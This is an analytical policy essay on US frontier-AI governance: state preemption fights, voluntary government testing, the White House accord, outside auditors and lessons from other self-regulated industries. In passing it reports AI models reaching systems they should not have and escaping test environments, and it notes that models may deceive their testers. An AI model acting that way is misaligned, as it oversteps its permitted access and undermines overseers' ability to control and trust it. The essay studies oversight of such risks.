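The Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI before they had federal safety rules to replace the state ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* recounts that on 20 November Republicans in Congress tried at the last minute to amend the annual defence bill with a preemption clause, which would have displaced state AI laws. That failed too, and President Trump turned to executive orders and then to a new set of company promises.

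### The December 2025 order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which used several means available to a president without Congress:

- The Attorney General would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, for instance on the ground that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce.
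- The Commerce Department would list the state laws it considered onerous, and states on the list could lose some federal broadband funding.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state laws.
- The president's advisers would draft a preemption bill for Congress. It was to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

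An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still had to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier models, unless a court struck it down or it was preempted by Congress or an agency authorized by Congress. The part of the order most relevant to SB 53 asked the Commerce Department to identify laws that violate the First Amendment by making developers disclose information. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure requirements. A developer could argue that the law forces it to publish opinions on disputed risks, but this argument is weakened because SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework says.

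States kept legislating despite the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois added a compulsory outside audit the following July.

### Voluntary testing and the withdrawal of two models

In early June 2026 Trump signed another order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order calls on the government to work with companies to protect computer systems from attack and American technology from theft. It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

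A draft that Politico published on 22 May had proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports, citing a consultant, that Trump delayed signing that version after objections from industry figures, including his former AI adviser David Sacks. Under the shorter period, if government testers find a serious weakness in the fourth week, a developer with a fixed launch date has only days to repair it.

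Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". PPC Land likewise connects the order to the Biden order that Trump had revoked, since both aimed to let the government see powerful models before the public did. Biden's order required developers to report the results of their own tests, whereas Trump's let officials test a model themselves, which is more useful, but only if the developer agreed.

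Refusal looked riskier within two weeks, after the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. They were designed mainly for goods like weapons parts and computer chips, which an exporter can sell to Americans without sending them abroad. A company that serves customers worldwide over the internet has much more trouble separating foreigners from Americans, so restricting foreign access can remove a model for everyone.

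OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result was licensing in practice, although the June order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

Lawfare's argument about the pressure on companies is persuasive. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best models for 19 days will think hard before refusing a request for access or a delay. But two episodes are weak evidence of a settled system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. The arrangement also lacks most of what makes ordinary licensing tolerable for applicants: a statement of what they must show, a deadline for officials and a right to appeal. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing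 Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still withholding information about its framework. Companies therefore couldn't know in advance what would satisfy the government, and the public couldn't tell whether officials were judging safety or something else.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued the same day replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the government's vocabulary, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord takes its name from this change and is not limited to machines more capable than people.

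*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, so their absence seems unlikely to reflect a general objection to such promises.

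The drafting is better documented than in 2023, when the White House did not name the drafters. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg at a state dinner the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, he was talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson and later circulated a draft. Huang gathered support for it, and he and administration officials helped shape the text. The account depends on anonymous sources, but Semafor and Politico each had several. If it is right, the head of a regulated company wrote, in about a week, the first version of the government's main safety agreement with the industry.

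The accord runs to a single page, plus a page of signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in most detail:

1. *Internal controls* that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
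2. *An internal team* that checks whether the controls are working and whether staff have fixed the problems they found.
3. *An independent external auditor or evaluator* that assesses whether the controls work.
4. *An independent committee of the board of directors* that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This design includes a way to check compliance, which the 2023 commitments lacked. One layer may catch a problem that another misses. Covering training as well as use also matters because the summer's escapes happened while companies were testing models.

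The promise about hacking is the accord's only control that requires a result. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed cases in which their models reached systems they should not have. An auditor who read "ensure" literally would have had to fail all three companies' controls as they stood that summer.

The other layers depend on what each company chooses to control. The accord sets no capability thresholds and doesn't require a company to hold back a model that is too dangerous. The same companies, apart from Nvidia, had promised in Seoul in 2024 to hold back such models, and Nvidia made that promise when it joined in 2025. A company could satisfy the accord by detecting a serious danger, reporting it to the board and adopting a weak remedy.

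Directors on such a committee may also be less independent than they appear, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and they hold their seats with his consent. They could still embarrass him by resigning or by recording an objection that a court might later read.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This could produce common tests, which would make the companies' results easier to compare. But US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, so the six companies face less legal risk in discussing how to test a model than in agreeing to delay one. The accord does not exempt them, and only Congress could provide a general exemption.

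### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. When asked about misuse of AI, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could respond. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

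The text suggests that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was only a start. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

Reactions differed mainly on whether companies can be trusted to act against their own interests. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the joint commitment as a step towards a self-regulatory standard and in many ways a positive one, though it leaves some questions unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end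 to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The two sides are partly judging different things. The accord is a sensible list of what a responsible company should have, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Pascal's objection is about what happens when a careful company loses customers to a careless one. The accord doesn't solve that problem, because a signatory that cuts corners faces no penalty except bad publicity, and Microsoft and Amazon made no promises under it.

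The promises may still gain legal force indirectly if a signatory includes its auditor and board committee in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, or if it falsely announces that it has hired an auditor.

### The dates announced in December

In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to deal with the companies. It is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and includes Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. On 3 December, after a meeting with the six signatories, the White House published the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

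| What each company should have | Due |
|---|---|
| A team of its own that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public roadmap for technical safety controls, with a timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent committee of the board (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

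These dates make the accord easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments. By New Year's Day, a reporter can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and expect a yes or no answer. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission is a vice chair of the force and attended the meeting, so the commission would find it hard to claim it didn't know what the companies promised.

The deadlines come in an odd order, though. An auditor ordinarily compares a company's conduct with a standard, but here each company hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to exist, and then writes those standards itself. A company could use the auditor's advice to write better standards, but the auditor would then be assessing rules it had helped to design.

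The pledges set no deadline for much of what would make an audit valuable. Stan points out that auditors have no date by which they must finish their work. A company could hire one on 31 December and receive the first report long after several new models had gone on sale. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and they can put any timeline they like in the roadmap. The pledges remain voluntary, with no common minimum standard and no penalty for missing a date.

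### Who would do the auditing

The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work.

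Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on accreditation would probably bring it business. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026) also comes from a firm that sells assurance services, EY. These commercial interests are a reason to be wary of the remedy Desai and Duggan prefer, especially if it would exclude smaller research groups that understand the models better. Desai's description of the gap is still accurate, since the one-page accord contains no such definitions.

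Two signatories had already given outsiders access under more detailed terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

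OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider can see | Who controls publication |
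|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified; reports go to a committee of the board |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Much of what an employee can see | METR, with narrow redactions by Anthropic |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with each | What falls within an agreed scope | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
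| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | Unredacted documents, under the bill's engrossed text | The developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days |

Anthropic's terms are the strongest in the table on access and publication. An evaluator who can read internal messages and watch a test as it runs may notice problems that the company would never have put in a report. But the arrangement is weaker than bank examination, to which it has been compared. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't refuse to be examined. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and its main sanction is to publish what it found.

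OpenAI's use of four groups brings in a wider range of expertise and makes it less likely that one friendly assessor will make the final judgment. The weak points are the scope and the delays. A finding published three weeks after a model's release can't help anyone decide whether to release it. Readers also can't tell what the redactions hide. OpenAI could reduce suspicion by stating what kind of information it removed and why, as SB 53 already generally requires for companies' own documents.

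The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" seems broad enough for Anthropic to count METR, and for OpenAI to count one of its four assessors, towards the December deadline. But this might leave some necessary checks undone. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to check whether an organisation has followed its procedures. Both skills are needed to find out whether a monitoring system could catch a deceptive model and whether staff left it switched on all year, but few organisations have both.

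METR also shows how hard it is to be independent in a small field. It invented the kind of safety framework that most of these companies now use, and it advised Anthropic on the first one. Its staff probably know as well as anyone where such a policy is likely to fail, but they are also examining a company whose basic approach they helped create. Excluding everyone with such a connection would leave very few qualified people, so requiring disclosure is more realistic than banning them.

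### OpenAI's federal blueprint and the bills in Congress

A company can withdraw from a voluntary audit, and several 2026 proposals would have Congress turn such promises into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, with revisions from Trahan in November. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was still an outline.

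OpenAI proposed its own plan in the same week as the Obernolte–Trahan draft, while its chief executive Sam Altman was meeting congressional leaders. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the plan's central idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that many of the building blocks already exist, citing developers' voluntary White House commitments and their work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

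Copying the states would give Congress rules that companies already know how to follow. It would also write some of the companies' own practices into federal law. Developers wrote safety frameworks in 2023, California's legislators built SB 53 around those frameworks, and Congress would build a federal law around SB 53. Unless somebody revisits the companies' freedom to set their own thresholds, the federal law would keep that too.

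Any federal bill therefore has to specify who writes the standard. Under the accord, the companies write it, partly through their regular meetings. OpenAI's blueprint supplies a good argument for giving officials a larger role, noting that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons that no private company can match. A company thus lacks some of the most relevant evidence when it decides how much help with a pathogen is too much. Officials could set that threshold, or at least review it, and still let companies choose their safeguards.

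Changing who chooses the auditor is easier than fixing the shortage of auditors. Under the accord, as in Illinois, the company picks and pays its own auditor. Congress could instead have a public body assign auditors from an approved list and charge the companies a fee. California's planned registry of AI auditors could serve as a model for the list, but the state does not have to create it until 2029, and a list with only a few qualified auditors would leave the public body little choice.

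Someone must also have the power to order a correction. The accord gives this power to a committee of the company's own directors. California's Attorney General has to persuade a court, while the European Commission can order a company to reduce a risk without going to court. In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that the federal government can already use export law to take a model off the market, without any safety statute. A statute might both strengthen and restrain this power by stating the grounds for an order and giving the company a chance to contest it. Developers who generally oppose regulation might prefer such a statute to another unexpected order under export law.

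### What would happen to state law

The hardest disagreement is over preemption. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, accepts that governments at several levels will share AI policy and that cities, for example, can license robotaxis. But in a comment quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, he argues that developing frontier models is "clearly interstate commerce" and merits a preemptive federal law. A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't sensibly train a separate one for Illinois.

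Ball makes a strong case for a federal law but a weaker one for displacing the existing state laws at once, because those laws are so similar that a developer can meet most of their requirements with one document. The burden would grow if other states adopted conflicting rules.

The effect of preemption also depends on the kind Congress chooses. A federal floor would set minimum duties and let states go further, while a ceiling would override stricter state rules, which could include New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and Illinois's annual audit. If Congress enacted only the accord's four layers and made them a ceiling, the country would gain an audit requirement but might lose the published frameworks and incident reports that states now require.

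Preemption bills often include a clause that spares general laws. California's case against OpenAI relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, so such a clause would probably let the case continue. States might then find it easier to sue a developer after an accident than to make the developer publish a safety plan beforehand.

### Congress after the midterms

None of the three proposals had become law when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress takes over in January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) forecasts that AI will be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

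Even if no bill passes, a committee could use subpoenas to seek the terms of the government's testing framework, the reasons for the June withdrawal and the first auditors' reports. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish any of these.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests. Any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Trump opposes legislation. Speaker Johnson told reporters in September that technological change had made an earlier House AI task force's recommendations obsolete less than two years after their publication. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but it has little bearing on a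 duty to hire a competent auditor.

Trump has wanted a single national rule since at least December 2025, and only Congress can pass one that reliably displaces state law. Democrats could demand binding safety duties in exchange for this preemption. They could cite the accord's language on codification to argue that the companies and the president have already accepted most of those duties. Legislators from California and New York would have to decide how much of their states' laws to give up for a federal version that a later Congress could weaken.

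## What happened in other industries where firms wrote their own safety plans

Long before lawmakers applied the approach to AI, US regulators required firms in other industries to write their own safety plans, or let them certify their own products. Pollution fell faster at factories that had to plan how to reduce it, and contamination fell in meat plants. But two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people after the aviation regulator let Boeing do part of the certification work. One likely reason for the difference is that food safety officials could test a chicken for Salmonella, while aviation officials depended on Boeing's staff to tell them about problems with a new design.

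### Factories that had to plan for less pollution

Massachusetts has an unusually light form of management-based regulation. Factories that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must analyse where they use them and write a plan for using less (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003, *Management-Based Regulation*). A state-authorised planner certifies the plan, which stays confidential, and the factory doesn't have to carry it out. Even so, about 80% of factories in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

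A law that requires firms to plan can work even if it doesn't require them to carry out their plans. Suppose a factory has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves it $1 million. The search is worth $100,000 on average, so if planning costs more than that, the factory won't search unless the law requires it. If it finds such a change, it will usually make it without being forced.

The calculation changes if the state enforces the plan. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the search reveals a change that the state would require because it helps the public, but that would cost the factory $2 million. The search now loses the factory $100,000 on average, before the cost of planning. The factory would rather not search, or would hide what it found. AI developers face a similar incentive under SB 53, because if a test reveals a dangerous ability, a developer's own framework could require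 it to delay a valuable model.

The strongest evidence that planning laws reduced pollution comes from a comparison between US states, fourteen of which adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not. The regulated plants reduced their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. A recession or cleaner technology would tend to affect both groups, so the larger fall among regulated plants suggests that the laws made a difference.

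Massachusetts's own figures probably overstate the effect of its law. The state credited the law with at least part of a 41% fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999. But pollution also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, which had no comparable programmes. Factories also had to report a chemical only above a threshold, so one that dropped just below it disappeared from the data, as if it had stopped polluting. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report by Stavins and Miller on research that included Bennear's study, attributes up to 40% of the state's observed decline in releases to this effect.

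*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) estimated the effect of a different set of state programmes, which mostly offered technical advice, grants and awards. The study followed nearly 6,500 factories over 16 years and found that the programmes cut annual releases by 11% to 15%. Some states also charged filing fees and penalised factories that failed to report, but these fees and penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

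These gains are useful but modest for a policy meant to prevent disasters. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the "mainstay" of environmental protection. The gains may also shrink over time, since a factory will probably find its cheapest savings in its first plan.

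### Hazard plans in meat and poultry plants

Government inspectors traditionally examined meat by sight and smell, which can't reveal most bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. Each plant charts its production process, lists the hazards at every stage and chooses the points where it can control them. For each point it sets a limit and decides how often staff will check it and what they will do if something goes wrong. A poultry plant might choose its chiller, set a maximum temperature and hold back any chicken that gets too warm.

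Plants did not need advance approval for their safety plans. Inspectors could read the records, watch the work, take samples and later find a plan inadequate. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors at every meat and poultry plant it oversaw. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates seafood, visited fish processors only once a year. On about half of those visits, the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so the inspector could only review paperwork.

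According to Coglianese and Lazer, inspectors who were constantly present at meat plants could judge whether a plant was following its safety plan, but lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. In 2000 and 2001 the department reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44. Of those, 42 had not completed their hazard analyses. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

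Contamination fell anyway. The table shows the share of samples that contained Salmonella. The figures come from the government and were reported in Restaurant Business' *HACCP report reveals drop salmonella contamination*.

| Product | Before HACCP | 1998 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens | 20% | 10.2% |
| Market hogs | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| Cows and bulls | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Steers and heifers | 1.0% | 0.3% |

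A later study, cited in Food Safety News' *25 years later*, found a similar fall of 56% for broiler chickens between 1995 and 2000, and 190,000 fewer illnesses from Salmonella on chicken.

These figures compare contamination before and after the rule, so they can't show how much of the fall the plans caused. *The Interplay of Regulation and Marketing Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, a study of meat and poultry plants, attributes about a third of the reduction in Salmonella to process regulations and two-thirds to actions that managers chose themselves. It is also hard to tell from the official figures whether the gains lasted, because the department changed its sampling in 2006. That change made comparisons with earlier years invalid, according to WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*.

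Meat became cleaner even though many plans were incomplete, probably because the government did not rely on plans alone. The USDA rule also set Salmonella limits for slaughter plants and producers of raw ground meat, and it required slaughter plants to test for E. coli, a sign of faecal contamination. These requirements gave even plants with poor plans a reason to produce cleaner meat. The department's inspection service, FSIS, said at the time that plans had to be combined with "objective means of verifying" results.

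In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the department had exceeded its authority in setting the limits, partly because the Salmonella tests counted bacteria that were already on the meat when it reached the plant. An AI developer could object on similar grounds if a regulator judged it by harm that depended heavily on what its users did. A legislature that wants regulators to enforce results should therefore give them clear authority to do so and choose results that firms largely control.

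### What the aviation regulator delegated to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf. This includes parts of the approval of a new design, as well as final checks on each aircraft before delivery. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives acted for the FAA.

Investigators blamed the two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, on new software that Boeing had developed for the aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

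The committee also found conflicts of interest and several cases in which Boeing's representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler reported that in 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. Boeing also withheld other safety information that no rule required it to share. The FAA's power to refuse certification was of little use against a danger the agency didn't know about.

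Another inquiry, by a committee the Transportation Secretary appointed, defended delegation and warned that "radical changes" could endanger aviation's very high level of safety, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. Both inquiries may be right. Delegation could work well for familiar parts, whose failures engineers understand, but badly for new software that only the manufacturer has studied closely, and frontier AI is much more like the new software.

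The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took up a reform bill in September 2020, and Congress enacted an aircraft certification law that December. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA must approve the people manufacturers choose to act on its behalf. These reforms address the missing information and the representatives' divided loyalties that the committee had documented.

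The FAA also took back the final checks on finished aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternating weeks. In July 2026, the FAA said both were reaching similar findings and let Boeing resume the checks for all of these aircraft (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Government inspectors still oversee Boeing's factories.

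Having Boeing and the FAA take turns checking finished aircraft was a sensible way to test the company's honesty and skill before trusting it again, although Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results. But the crashes resulted from a flawed design, so the test is weak evidence of whether Boeing's staff would now report a problem with a new design.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation is most useful where firms differ greatly and officials can't easily measure the harm. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) makes this case for AI. General-purpose models have so many uses, and change so quickly, that a uniform performance test would fit them badly. Regulators could still require a narrower product, such as an AI-assisted braking system, to pass the same test as any other brake.

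However, this doesn't show that firms' own plans will work. If officials can't measure the harm, they also can't easily tell a good plan from a bad one.

Frontier AI largely fails the condition that results be measurable. A regulator can count bacteria on meat, but a lack of deaths doesn't show that an AI developer's framework is good, because a developer with a poor one may cause no deaths for years. Tests of dangerous abilities are an imperfect substitute, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Escapes from test environments are easier to count, but the Massachusetts data show how a reporting threshold can hide what happens below it. SB 53's threshold excluded even the attack on Hugging Face.

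One condition is that officials can judge a plan. The EU partly meets it through its AI Office, but California has no equivalent. Meat inspectors were in every plant every day, but this did not enable them to evaluate a hazard analysis, which suggests that expertise matters more than the number of inspectors.

*Power to reject a plan.* The US state laws and the EU Code don't require developers to get their frameworks approved in advance, although advance approval would be more practical for AI than for most industries. Coglianese and Lazer note that US regulators did not approve fish processors' plans in advance, but Canada's better-funded regulator did. A US rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, too many for regulators to review each plan closely before approving it. By contrast, only about a dozen AI developers had published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025.

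Coglianese and Lazer also expect early involvement by officials to help most when it is hard to say in advance what makes a plan acceptable, as it is with AI. The main objection is delay, because developers revise their frameworks as models change, and a long backlog at the reviewing office, like those at the Department of Agriculture, could leave a company following an outdated plan.

AI developers choose their own outside evaluators, and will also choose their auditors for the compulsory audits in Illinois. Outside evaluation is better than relying only on a company's own employees, as the FAA did at Boeing, but weaker than government inspection. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a private auditor has a reason to please its client, so the regulator has to supervise the auditor as well as the firm. Occasional government tests of the same models, like the FAA's alternating weeks, would help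 reveal whether a developer or its auditor was being too lenient.

The chemical industry may be the closest precedent for rare disasters. After an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators required firms to analyse what could go wrong in their facilities and write procedures to prevent it. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of these rules dates from 1992, so some of the fall probably had other causes.

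The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* warns that rules meant mainly to prevent rare catastrophes are inherently difficult to assess, and finds that claims about the merits of different types of regulation are "too often anecdotal".

Chemical companies have many small accidents to learn from, and the causes of a small leak may resemble those of a large one. It is less clear that AI developers can learn much about the worst risks from minor incidents. If a model breaks out of a test environment, the developer learns of a weakness in its own controls, but little about whether another model could help someone make a biological weapon. Unlike the salmonella that meat inspectors test for, an AI model may also deceive its testers, and SB 53 treats a model's deception of its own developer as a possible safety incident.

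## Is this co-regulation or delegation of rulemaking?

Firms' own safety plans worked best in industries where officials could measure the results or judge the plans. Officials mostly can't do either for frontier AI, so it matters a great deal who decides how much safety a plan must provide. In co-regulation, a public authority sets the goals. California's SB 53 instead lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, which is arguably the most important goal, so the legislature has delegated part of its rulemaking in the ordinary sense of the words. That delegation is probably lawful and isn't necessarily unwise.

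### The case for building on companies' frameworks

Developers run the tests and see the failures first, and a regulator without this knowledge may end up adopting the industry's views anyway. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the former White House adviser Dean Ball (2025) points out that regulators in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to the firms they oversee. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a capable agency. His example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. The bureau has often had bipartisan support, but it has too little money and its computer systems are outdated.

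Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 16 months, or grows roughly 70% a year. At that rate, 16 months after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with half as many, and SB 53 would not cover the new model unless lawmakers had lowered the threshold. Ball estimates much faster growth, about 400% a year. Legislators would struggle to keep up at either rate, whereas a company can rewrite its own framework in days.

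Once companies have to publish their frameworks, outsiders can compare them and press the weaker companies to improve. METR, SaferAI and the Midas Project have made such comparisons. There is less evidence that the pressure works, because several leading companies weakened their promises while these groups were watching. Still, few people would have noticed the changes if the documents had been private. The Reason Foundation hopes that disclosure will also let lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. But it warns that companies may treat the reports as a formality, since large developers must file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed.

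Perhaps the best argument for such laws is that legislatures can pass them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York repealed its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models before the ban took effect. Even a harsh critique, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, acknowledges that SB 53 reflects what California's political process would accept. Newsom, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*, defended the law by saying it "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. A modest law also gives other legislators something to improve. Illinois copied most of SB 53 nine months later and added an annual audit.

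### The case against

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, agrees that SB 53 was a good first step. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls it "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. Even if a developer discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 does not itself require the developer to reduce it.

ARI argues that a company could comply with the law while admitting that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A committee analysis for the California Assembly supports this reading, describing the law as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. Few companies would publish such an admission, because customers, reporters and anyone suing for negligence could use it against them, so vague promises are a more likely problem.

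The Stanford analysis rates SB 53 against ten principles and finds no more than "partial" alignment with any of them. It says the law requires "disclosure of intentions", whereas safety would require companies to demonstrate what they can do. The ratings are low partly because the principles cover matters such as rights over training data, which a law on catastrophic risk was never meant to settle. The criticism is fairer on accountability and governance, where the analysis notes that the law requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator.

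Another worry is that the leading companies' practices will become the standard for everyone. Ball expects this and considers it an advantage, since the leaders have the most resources to develop good practices. But companies can also end up agreeing only to what the most reluctant of them will accept. Most company frameworks in SaferAI's evaluation had no dedicated executive risk officer, so a standard based on the industry consensus of 2025 would not have required one.

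Finally, voters can't remove the people who set the thresholds. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the White House accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government's separate framework for testing models before release is even harder for voters to judge, because they can't read it. ARI (2026) published a letter of 9 September in which advocates urged Trump to make the framework public.

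Defenders can reply that voters still choose the legislators and California's Attorney General, and that nobody elected the thirteen experts who wrote the EU Code either. Both points are true, but when a company writes a weak threshold, legislators can blame the company instead of having to defend the threshold at the next election, as they would if they had voted for it themselves.

### When rivals set the terms

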